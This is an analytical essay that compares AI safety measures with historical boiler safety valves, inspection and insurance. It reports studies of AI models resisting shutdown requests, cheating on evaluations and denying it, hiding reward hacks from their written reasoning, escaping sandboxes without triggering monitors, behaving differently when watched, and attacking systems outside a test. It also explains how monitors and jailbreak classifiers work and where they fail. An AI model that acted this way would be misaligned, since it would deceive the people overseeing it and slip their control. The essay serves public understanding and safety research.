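These objections are effective against claims that resistance is nearly inevitable, because training does not pick goals at random. They are less effective against Yudkowsky and Soares, who also think that models generalise, but expect them to do so in ways that developers did not intend. A dog's obedience is only modest evidence about this, since people bred and trained dogs over thousands of years, and an owner can usually overpower one.

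At least one developer, Anthropic, now explicitly aims for its AI models to accept human control. Under *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, Claude models are to give general priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight when their aims conflict. The stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This priority is meant to be firmer than the robot's acceptance of oversight in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work. That robot also accepts oversight because it may be wrong, but it stops once it becomes sure enough of itself.

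A written rule only instructs the people and programs that train a model. The steamboat law of 1852 also stated clearly what engineers must not do to a safety valve, but inspectors still had to check whether the engineers obeyed.

### How models behave in tests

AI models have sometimes acted against shutdown or monitoring in tests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often seven models failed to obey a request to stop. The models disobeyed in about 2% of 63,000 tests, and each disobeyed at least once, even though they could check that the request was genuine.

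The rate of disobedience varied widely around the average. One model, Qwen 3.8 27B, disobeyed in about 1% of tests on one set of software tasks and nearly 12% on another. Obedience in one setting did not reliably carry over to the next, which gives some support to people who doubt that training generalises as developers intend. Models sometimes carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine, and said that they wanted to finish the work. The apprentice at Greenwich was reportedly impatient to finish a job too, but a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour.

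A model that stops too readily is also a problem, because an outsider could send it a false request. In tests where the models could not check who was asking, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 false requests, while Qwen obeyed none. But without such a check, Qwen also ignored nearly half of the genuine requests on one set of tasks, compared with 4% for Gemini. Most of the models obeyed genuine requests much more often when they could check them. A good stop mechanism for an AI system therefore needs something like a lock and key, so that only authorised people can use it.

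A model can defeat a safeguard by cheating on a task as well as by resisting shutdown. It cheats when it passes a check without doing the work the check was supposed to measure. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. An evaluator who misses the cheating may credit a model with an ability it does not have.

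A model that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it. Biyani and colleagues report that outside judges found their tests harder to recognise when they used real developers' conversations instead of standard benchmark tasks.

In Wiener's terms, these systems fall somewhere between nature and an opponent. Unlike rust, some of them respond to the checks placed on them. But they mostly stop when asked, and most of their failures don't look like the long-term bluffing that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. A system that was good at bluffing would also pass most of these tests, so good results are weaker evidence of safety for more capable models.

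### What stopping would mean

Even a system that always obeys needs a safe state to stop in. For a chatbot on a single computer, switching off the computer is probably enough. Soares and colleagues consider a machine partway through constructing a building. Letting go of its heavy equipment at once could injure people nearby, while taking down everything it had started would require part of it to keep running for hours or days. They conclude that defining a safe shutdown is a difficult problem in itself.

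Boiler engineers faced a simpler version of this problem with steamboats, which could drift ashore if they lost all their steam. An AI system that runs part of a hospital or a power grid would similarly need to hand over its work before it stopped. The handover would itself be an active safeguard, because it would depend on staff or another system being ready to take over.

Dependence on the system also makes people less willing to stop it. In the off-switch game, turning the robot off cost nothing. Suppose instead that an important service relies on it, so that turning it off costs 15. A faultless human would still block the action worth -20, but would save only 5 points by doing so. The expected values become:

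**act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (-20) = -2**

**turn off: -15**

**wait for a faultless human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (-15) = 0**

Waiting is now only 2 points better than the next best choice, down from 6. If the human makes a mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth -1.7, and its advantage over acting at once shrinks to 0.3. If turning the system off lost more than 20 points, a sensible human would never press the switch, even to prevent the bad action, so a working switch would provide no protection.

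A backup that takes over the service would reduce the harm from stopping the model. A second copy of the same model would be a poor backup because it would probably share the fault that made people want to stop the first. Older software or trained staff could do the job without that fault, though more slowly, as long as somebody kept the software working and the staff in practice.

An AI model can also be hard to shut down because, unlike a boiler, it can be in many places at once. It is a long list of numbers that anyone with access can copy, and turning off one copy does not stop the others. A company that runs every copy on its own computers can in principle stop them all if it knows where they are. Once it has published the numbers for anyone to download, it has no way to turn off every copy.

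An AI agent might also start other agents to help with its work. *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that Thornley's design does not by itself prevent this. Exact copies would be as neutral about shutdown as the original, and the original would not give up anything to hide them, so people would probably notice them. People would still have to find and stop each copy.

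## What can be measured and predicted about AI failures

A safeguard that stopped an AI model before anyone had to track down its copies would need a signal to respond to. A boiler's safety valve responded to steam pressure, which a gauge could show. Engineers eventually learned how much pressure a given shell could bear, and the valve was simple enough to test by hand. Developers and governments measure many things about AI models, but none of these measurements yet shows how close a model is to causing harm.

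### Training compute and average error

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest quantity to measure. A developer can calculate it before training from the number of chips and how long they will run, which is why California's vetoed bill used it as a threshold. Compute measures the input to training, as a coal bill measures the fuel used by a furnace.

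Compute does predict one thing very well. Language models learn by predicting the next fragment of a text, and their average error falls smoothly as developers add compute. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law, and its simplest form is:

**average error = floor + constant ÷ compute^exponent**

Language models can't remove all error in predicting text, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. The rest of the error falls as a power law in training compute. With an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks it by about 11%. Developers can fit the curve to small models and estimate the error of a much larger one before training it. This resembles failure physics, the quantitative relation that let engineers set a safety valve, except that it predicts average error rather than failure.

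An average can hide a large change in a small part of what it covers. Suppose one passage in 10,000 concerns a dangerous subject, and a new model is competent in that subject where the previous model was not, so the error on those passages falls from 3 to 1. This lowers the average error across all passages by only 0.0002, which nobody would notice.

The error measures how well a model predicts text, and people write about cruel and dishonest behaviour as well as good behaviour. A model that accurately predicts what a liar will say next has a low error on that text. Whether the model lies to its own users depends largely on later training, which the formula does not include.

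### Capability scores and dangerous-capability tests

A capability index combines a model's results on many tests into one number. The closest equivalent in boiler engineering is Thurston's calculation of stored energy, which gave how high a boiler could fly if it burst, but not how likely it was to burst. A more capable model could likewise do more damage if something went wrong. An index therefore helps people decide how much care a model needs, but it doesn't show how likely the damage is.

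Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can, for example, break into a computer system or help with hazardous biology. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, in fields that included cyber attacks, chemistry and biology. A high score shows that a model has the ability, but a low score doesn't rule it out, because the testers may not have found the best way to draw it out.

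Other tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) followed several real incidents in which AI agents, told only to complete a cybersecurity test, attacked systems outside it. AISI used another language model to simulate the whole setting, so no real system could be harmed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two of the company's earlier models. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the results do not show how many of these attacks the filters would have stopped.

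Testing gives useful evidence about a kind of failure that people already know of, but rare failures are harder to measure. If a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. That rate still allows up to about 300 failures in a million uses.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. John Taylor's boiler passed a cold-water test that left out the effect of heat, and then cracked in use. AI tests can also differ from real use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

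Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not much help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in AISI's study would not admit to cheating when asked.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In 1817 Timothy Bramah warned that a severe pressure test could damage a sound boiler, though the damage would be limited to that boiler. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a cyber test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and added monitoring during tests.

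### Written reasoning as a gauge

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second AI model can read this text alongside a record of the first model's actions and raise an alarm. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from this evidence what a model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several rival developers and elsewhere, called written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

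Monitoring a model's written reasoning comes closer to a pressure gauge than the other candidates do, because it can show trouble while the model is still working. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that reading the reasoning can work far better than watching only actions and outputs. In 2026 an OpenAI agent took part in a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its monitor of written reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor was not running. Nobody can forget to switch on a lever valve, although people did tie them down.

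*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, gives the accuracy of such a monitor as a single score:

**score = share of bad runs caught × share of good runs cleared**

A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and clears 95% of good ones scores about 0.86 when the two rates are multiplied. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no good runs. The score doesn't account for how common bad runs are. If 10 runs in 10,000 are bad, the first monitor catches 9 of them but also raises about 500 false alarms, so reviewers have to check more than 50 alarms, on average, to find each bad run.

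Davies and Bearman set out five conditions that must all hold before anyone can rely on a model's written reasoning as a gauge. The model must need written reasoning for hard tasks. The reasoning must be in language that people can read, and it must match the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than it could from the model's actions alone.

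Reading a mercury gauge required fewer assumptions than interpreting a model's written reasoning does, because the steam pushed the mercury up directly. The reasoning is another output of the model, and training can change how it relates to what the model does.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google DeepMind's safety document for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The company looked at a small training run that had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Some of the model's solutions were reward hacks, which earn a reward by a trick instead of doing the task. The model did not mention 11.2% of these hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacks in its solutions rose by 26%, while words about them in its reasoning fell by 61%.

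If the number of tricks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, while the number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. An observer who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking, much as the engineer at Morewood Lake read a clogged gauge and thought the pressure was low.

In a comparable run without that pressure, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although it comes from a small run that was not part of any released model. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that rewarding the wrong thing during training can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

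### How fast the gauge is losing accuracy

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how AI systems might become harder to oversee. In its tests of unreleased models, AISI then tracked the properties that oversight depends on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

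AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes for a general audience a study in which researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write down any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model in the study. Both times are estimates, but they imply a nearly sevenfold increase in the difficulty of problems a model can solve without writing down steps that a monitor could read.

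The researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The study doesn't show how often models do anything like this without being told to.

In another experiment, researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% of all its runs in the weakest sandbox ended in an undetected escape.

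AISI tested an early version of that model with its safeguards off, so the percentage does not describe the released product. The newest model in the study, code-named DERWENT, succeeded without an alarm in 32% of its attempts. That rate is well above those of the older models but below that of Mythos 5.2, so success rates have not risen with every new model.

Some models also changed their behaviour according to whether anyone was watching, whereas a pressure gauge reads the same with or without an inspector present. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor.

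AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs a lot of reasoning. But its researchers see no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied four possible influences on monitorability: pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on text), the model's architecture, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training data that other models had written. As indirect measures of monitorability, they used how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning.

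Better pretraining and some architectural changes made models more capable without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase their control over what they wrote. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

They measure pretraining by perplexity, another way to express average error. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next fragment of text is as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely ones. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning, and wants every leading developer to publish this relation for its own models.

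Average error therefore helps predict something relevant to safety: roughly how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. A developer can estimate a new model's average error from a scaling law, and use it to judge in advance how far to trust the model's written reasoning as a gauge. The developer still can't predict from this estimate whether the model will misbehave.

The evidence on models' control over their reasoning is less consistent. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and got worse with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can instead improve this control. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the link between this control and monitorability depends on which tests the researchers choose, so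 low control is only weak reassurance that a model can be monitored.

Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, and Google DeepMind as saying that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's past models, although Argon's reasoning remains legible. OpenAI released Astra anyway. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on that release, predicts that this kind of monitoring will probably never be easier than it is now.

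Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI gave its customers only summaries of the reasoning, and some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. Developers have reason to withhold the full text, since competitors could train their own models on it. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reported all five of the measurements they recommend, but that each had been reported by at least one developer.

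### Measurements inside the model

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a model without relying on what it writes. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using labeled examples, such as conversations marked harmful or harmless.

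*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Anthropic to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tested the probes on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get such information out of a model. When set to refuse 0.1% of a large collection of ordinary conversations, a probe that read every layer let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, nearly matching a separate AI model trained for the same job. For a mid-sized model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per fragment of text, while even a small separate model needs around 8 billion.

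These results are impressive for a probe so simple, but it can be simple only because the model has already done the difficult processing. Its weights fit one model's activations, so engineers can't test it apart from that model. It also detects the subject of a conversation, not the model's intention. Researchers can label a conversation about nerve gas with some confidence, but they have far fewer reliable examples of a model planning to deceive someone, because they seldom know for certain when that is happening.

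### Filters that block above a threshold

The nearest thing to a safety valve in current AI systems is a classifier, a program that scores a model's input or output and blocks it if the score is too high. Anthropic's classifiers guard against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the first version, which added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real requests.

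Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that system and compared it with three newer ones. They paid people to try to make each system answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Cost, compared with the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
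|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear. The last system is cheap because the probe reads everything and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the more expensive classifier. For that traffic, the two scores combine as follows:

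**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

Anthropic measured the refusal rate of 0.05% over a month without blocking any requests. That is one request in 2,000, or 5,000 a day for a service that handles ten million a day. The rate is an upper limit on false alarms, since some of those requests may have been real attacks.

The improvement in protection is less certain than it looks in the table. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% probability of producing one or none by chance. The attempts were also not random trials, because the attackers learned as they went and Cunningham and colleagues changed the payments and some of the questions between rounds. Still, in 1,736 hours of work, the attackers found no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

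Expert attackers outside the paid programme did find such attacks on the two-stage system that had no probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, describes a similar pattern across the industry. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but every system they tested remained vulnerable.

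A classifier has a threshold, as a safety valve does, but its behaviour is harder to predict. Anyone can calculate the pressure at which a lever valve will lift from its area, its weight and two lengths. A classifier's score comes from an AI model's many numbers, which training has adjusted to fit examples. For inputs outside those examples, nobody can say exactly which ones the classifier will block without trying them. Unlike steam, an attacker can also search for inputs that get through. A published miss rate therefore applies to a particular set of attackers at a particular time.

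A classifier is also an active safeguard. It needs power, working software and a connection to the model, and its operator can turn it off, as AISI did for its tests of GPT-6 Astra. It fits none of the IAEA's four grades of passive device.

The separate classifier has some of the valve's other advantages. It is an AI model itself, but it can be smaller than the one it guards, and engineers can run millions of tests on it without wearing it out, which they couldn't do with a fusible plug.

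Combining two detectors also helps if they don't miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those from two separate classifiers, and that the mixed pair stopped more attacks. Some common-cause failures remain likely because both detectors were trained on similar data. Both also depend on the same company's list of forbidden subjects, so they would miss a danger left off that list.

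### Fuses, cables and power switches

Hardware limits come closer to being passive. A fuse is a metal strip that melts when too much current flows through it, so it works much like a fusible plug and needs no software. But the current shows only how hard the chips are working, and a model uses about as much electricity to explain how to bake bread as to explain how to make a poison.

A cable with a fixed maximum speed is more useful. Suppose a model consists of a trillion numbers of two bytes each, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy the whole model in under half an hour over a connection that carries ten billion bits a second, but would need about six months over one that carries a million. The slower connection could still carry some 20,000 words a second, enough to serve a fair number of readers. The speed limit is a good safeguard against the escape or theft of the whole model because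 the model's size can be measured and bears directly on that danger. It does not protect against a harmful message, since a page of text would get through in a few hundredths of a second.

Removing the connection is safer still, and resembles inherent safety because it removes the route the harm would take. In AISI's incident, agents without internet access could not have reached the people they acted against. AISI had connected them because real attackers have internet access, and a test without it would have shown less about what the agents could do. Most commercial agents need some connection to be useful.

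A power cut-off can also be fail-safe. An electromagnet holds a switch closed, and a spring opens the switch if the magnet loses its current. If that current depends on a signal that staff must renew every few hours, the computers stop when the staff disappear or somebody cuts the signal cable. Reactor control rods that drop by gravity after a trip work in a similar way, and the IAEA puts them in the lowest of its grades of passive safety. But somebody must decide whether to renew the signal, and that decision depends on the same uncertain measurements. Staff who renew it out of habit will keep the switch closed even when it should open.

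Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, makes a similar point about the security measures developers took after the incidents of 2026. Verma argues that AI's capabilities have outpaced the ability to detect a loss of control, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. That last claim holds for any barrier that opens and closes on somebody's judgement, but it goes a little too far for physical limits, because a slow cable hinders a theft whether or not anyone notices it.

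### The case for a science of AI failures

Good gauges for AI may still be possible. Boilers with working valves were in use for more than a century before the Franklin Institute's experiments. AI researchers can do some things the Institute's experimenters could not, such as running the same model thousands of times, recording everything that happens inside it, and changing one part of its training to see the effect. Google DeepMind's comparison of two training runs is a small example.

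Developers could also copy the EBR-II engineers, who checked their predictions before each harder test. An AI developer could predict how often its next model would misbehave in a given test, publish the figure and compare it with the result. Repeated success would be much stronger evidence of understanding than good scores alone. The predictions would also have to hold for new kinds of models. Johnson's measurements of iron still applied to the next boiler if it was made of similar iron, but changing a model's architecture can change how much it does without written reasoning.

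In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that there is a long way to go. He titles one section "Intellect we don't fully understand".

Another hope is to prove that a system is safe instead of measuring how often it fails. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a three-part plan for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

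The labour of writing such proofs used to be a strong objection to the plan. That objection is much weaker now that AI systems write very large proofs in languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Like the lever valve, the checker is easy to trust because it is simple, far simpler than the AI that wrote the proof. A false step fails the check whether or not the AI is honest.

The harder part is specifying what to prove. An engineer can specify that the pressure in a boiler must stay below 110 psi and prove that a controller keeps it there. But if corrosion had weakened the shell, the proof would help only if the world model included corrosion. For an AI agent, the specification might be that it never helps anyone build a weapon. Somebody would have to define "helps" and "weapon" precisely enough for a computer, and describe how people might use a chemistry lesson years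 later.

Mistakes in the world model also limit how much assurance a proof can give. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important. The proof doesn't cover those cases, so on this evidence alone the chance of disaster could be as high as about 1%. Better knowledge of the world would reduce that figure, but writing more proofs would not.

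Proofs are more promising for properties of a computer than for properties of the world. Engineers can state precisely, without defining harm, that no message leaves a machine except through one channel. The Darlington shutdown system suited mathematical methods for a similar reason, since its job was narrow enough to write down. AI that writes long proofs could extend these methods to larger programs, including the sandboxes that hold AI agents and the software that cuts off their power. Such a proof would still assume that the hardware works as its makers describe, and it would not show which messages in the permitted channel were dangerous.

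## Inspection, insurance and codes for AI

Boiler inspectors and insurers were useful before anyone could predict exactly when a given boiler would fail. They found thin plates and stuck valves, and often somebody had the power to act on what they found. Several writers hope that similar institutions could make AI safer even while its failures remain hard to measure. Their plans can work only if accidents are local and survivable enough to learn from, and if someone can find tampering and punish it. Boilers eventually met both conditions, at least in part.

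### The argument from history

McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, point out that shipping, steam boilers and electricity were all very dangerous at first. They call the later improvement in safety "the story of the insurance industry". In their account, insurers charge more for greater risks, so companies have a reason to design safer boilers.

The boiler record supports only part of this. Hartford Steam Boiler's premiums gave owners little reason to keep pressures down. Its inspections and the threat of refusing coverage probably did more. Ending the use of lap joints in boilers also took a code backed by state law.

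McGregor and Hostetler's own proposal is closer to inspection than to pricing. A company would turn each requirement for its AI system into a set of test cases with a measurable pass mark. It would run the tests after every change and add new cases after each accident. A separate team or an outside "evaluation authority" would keep the test cases secret from the engineers.

Keeping tests secret matters much more for AI than it did for boilers. A boilermaker who knew that the inspector would test at 150 psi still had to build a boiler that could hold 150 psi. An AI developer who knows the test questions can train a model on the answers, which raises its score without making it safer. In 2015 a research team used several fake accounts to tune its program to a private image-recognition test, and the organisers banned the team.

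Test scores can also mislead when nobody has cheated. In 2019, Facebook launched a contest to find programs that could detect faked videos. One program correctly classified about 83% of the videos Facebook had made for the purpose but only 57% of videos from real users, and its rank fell from 1st to 905th.

Two later versions of the historical argument come from people with a stake in it. The founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, argued in 2025 that insurance, safety standards and audits would reinforce one another. Their company sells insurance that depends on such audits. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations that would verify AI systems for insurers and courts. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored CSIS's research.

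CSIS gives good examples of insurers who raised safety standards. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and cities still base their fire rules on its model codes. Car insurers set up a research institute in 1959, and its crash tests have influenced car design for decades. But these examples are all successes, so they don't show how often insurers fail to raise standards, or why.

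### When insurance makes an activity safer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to explain both the successes and the failures. Trout works for AIUC, but the company did not fund the research.

The model starts from the ideal amount of care, the point at which another dollar spent on precautions would prevent a dollar's worth of expected harm. Real companies often take less care than this. Buying insurance can reduce their care further because the insurer now pays for accidents, which economists call moral hazard. The insurer can increase care by inspecting, setting conditions, refusing bad customers or paying for safety research. Insurance makes the activity safer only if these measures increase care by more than moral hazard reduces it.

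Suppose the ideal amount of care scores 100 and an uninsured company manages 60. Insurance lowers this to 45. If the insurer's efforts add 30, the company ends up at 75, so insurance has helped. If they add only 10, it ends up at 55 and would have been safer without insurance. A company that already scored 100 would have nothing to gain. In the model, the effect of insurance on safety therefore depends first on how far care falls short, and then on how much of the gap an insurer is likely to close.

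A company may take too little care because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million. A precaution that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $5 million.

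If the company had to buy full insurance at a fair price, the same precaution would cut its premium from $100 million to $50 million, so the precaution would be worth the cost. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. A law would also have to require the insurance, because no company would choose to pay $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million.

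Trout lists other reasons companies take too little care. Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy the results. Managers may expect to leave before a rare disaster happens. Companies may count on a government rescue, and people tend to treat very small chances as zero. The shortfall is usually greatest for rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders, who can't switch to another company as worried customers can.

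How much of the gap an insurer closes depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the market. Insurers work hardest on large policies, and they find slowly changing risks easier to handle. Specialist insurers know what to look for. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, have an especially good record because those customers keep the savings from fewer accidents. An insurer with few rivals has more reason to pay for safety research, since fewer competitors can use the results to take its customers.

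Boilers fit this model fairly well. An explosion could kill workers and neighbours who had no say in the boiler's upkeep, and for much of the century owners paid little for those deaths. Hartford was a specialist that at first had no American rivals, and iron corroded in much the same way from one decade to the next. When British owners insured a boiler for only £100, the insurer sometimes didn't inspect it, as the model predicts. Under the model, Hartford's early policies also had a weakness, because they did not cover deaths or injuries. The company stood to lose no more on a boiler that threatened many people than on one that threatened the same amount of property but fewer people.

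Trout sees a large gap for insurers to close in frontier AI. Developers are racing for market share, and one serious accident could damage the reputation of all of them. Young companies with optimistic founders may also underestimate the risk of rare disasters. The largest developers are wealthy enough that limited assets matter less than these other causes.

The gap is less likely to close because AI changes quickly, courts have not settled who is liable for what, and insurers have very little data on losses. Insurers also find it especially hard to reduce losses from crime and deliberate misuse, which account for many of the worst fears about AI in biology and hacking.

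Trout therefore thinks the result would depend on how a government designed a law that made developers buy insurance:

| | Weak design | Preferred design |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of frontier models |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophic risks, which insurers may not exclude |
| Amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
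| Who may provide it | Almost anyone, including a developer's own subsidiary | A highly rated insurer that the developer does not own alone |

With the weak design, insurers would mostly cover ordinary mistakes, exclude disasters where they could, and wait for data. With the preferred design, no ordinary insurer would offer enough cover, so developers would have to form a mutual or the government would make insurers share the risk.

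From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost 6% to 10% of the sum insured each year. Cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At 10%, ignoring the insurer's costs, premiums would pay for one total loss every ten years, whereas Hartford's early rate allowed for one every 200 years. The difference probably reflects how little insurers know about AI more than how dangerous it is.

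### What insurers do now

Most large insurers are preparing to avoid covering AI risks. CSIS reports that by April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. More than 60 insurance groups have filed such exclusions. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG has obtained the right to use them but says it has no plans to.

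A few specialists do offer cover. Munich Re's aiSure pays out if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level, so somebody has to keep measuring it. McGregor and Hostetler argue, as a rough test, that if Munich Re could not insure a system's performance, nobody is really governing that system. The test suits a program that filters online content, because people can count its errors. An insurer could not write the same policy against the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon, because nobody has an accuracy figure for that.

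AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer. It requires certification under AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside evaluators repeat the tests every quarter. This is the closest current equivalent to Hartford's rule that owners had to repair a boiler before the company would insure it. But a boiler usually took years to corrode, while a developer can replace the model inside an agent the day after a test.

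AI developers have little insurance for their size. According to CSIS, OpenAI has up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

Developers' contracts also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what a business paid it in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. If a business pays $50,000 a year and the model causes it $5 million of damage, OpenAI owes at most $50,000. The company best able to fix the model then has little reason to insure against the model's faults, unless victims who aren't party to the contract can sue it directly.

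Insurers have good reason to be cautious. One of the smallest AI losses on record is the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot gave a customer false information, and Anthropic's settlement was more than a million times larger. Insurers can't base a price on the average of losses that vary so widely. Claims data also goes out of date quickly. If an insurer needs three years of claims to set a rate and developers replace their models every year, the rate will always be based on models that few people still use.

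Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries are exaggerated. According to CSIS, they think existing policies already pay some AI claims and expect a separate market to grow, as one did for cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance took about twenty years to become a successful business, and it may have done little for security. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied its record in 2025 to see what it implied for AI. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price, made shallow security demands and often failed to enforce them. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped fund further attacks. Trout, citing the same study, adds that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about breaches, which reduced their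 customers' liability without reducing the danger.

AI insurers will have two problems that cyber insurers had and boiler insurers did not. Hartford's inspectors could climb into a boiler and hit the plates with a hammer, but cyber insurers never had tools that let them see as clearly into a customer's defences. Cyber insurers also faced hackers who changed their methods, while rust kept damaging boilers in the same way.

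CSIS argues from this history that the means of inspection should be built first. It proposes, among other things, a shared record of AI accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standard data on these accidents.

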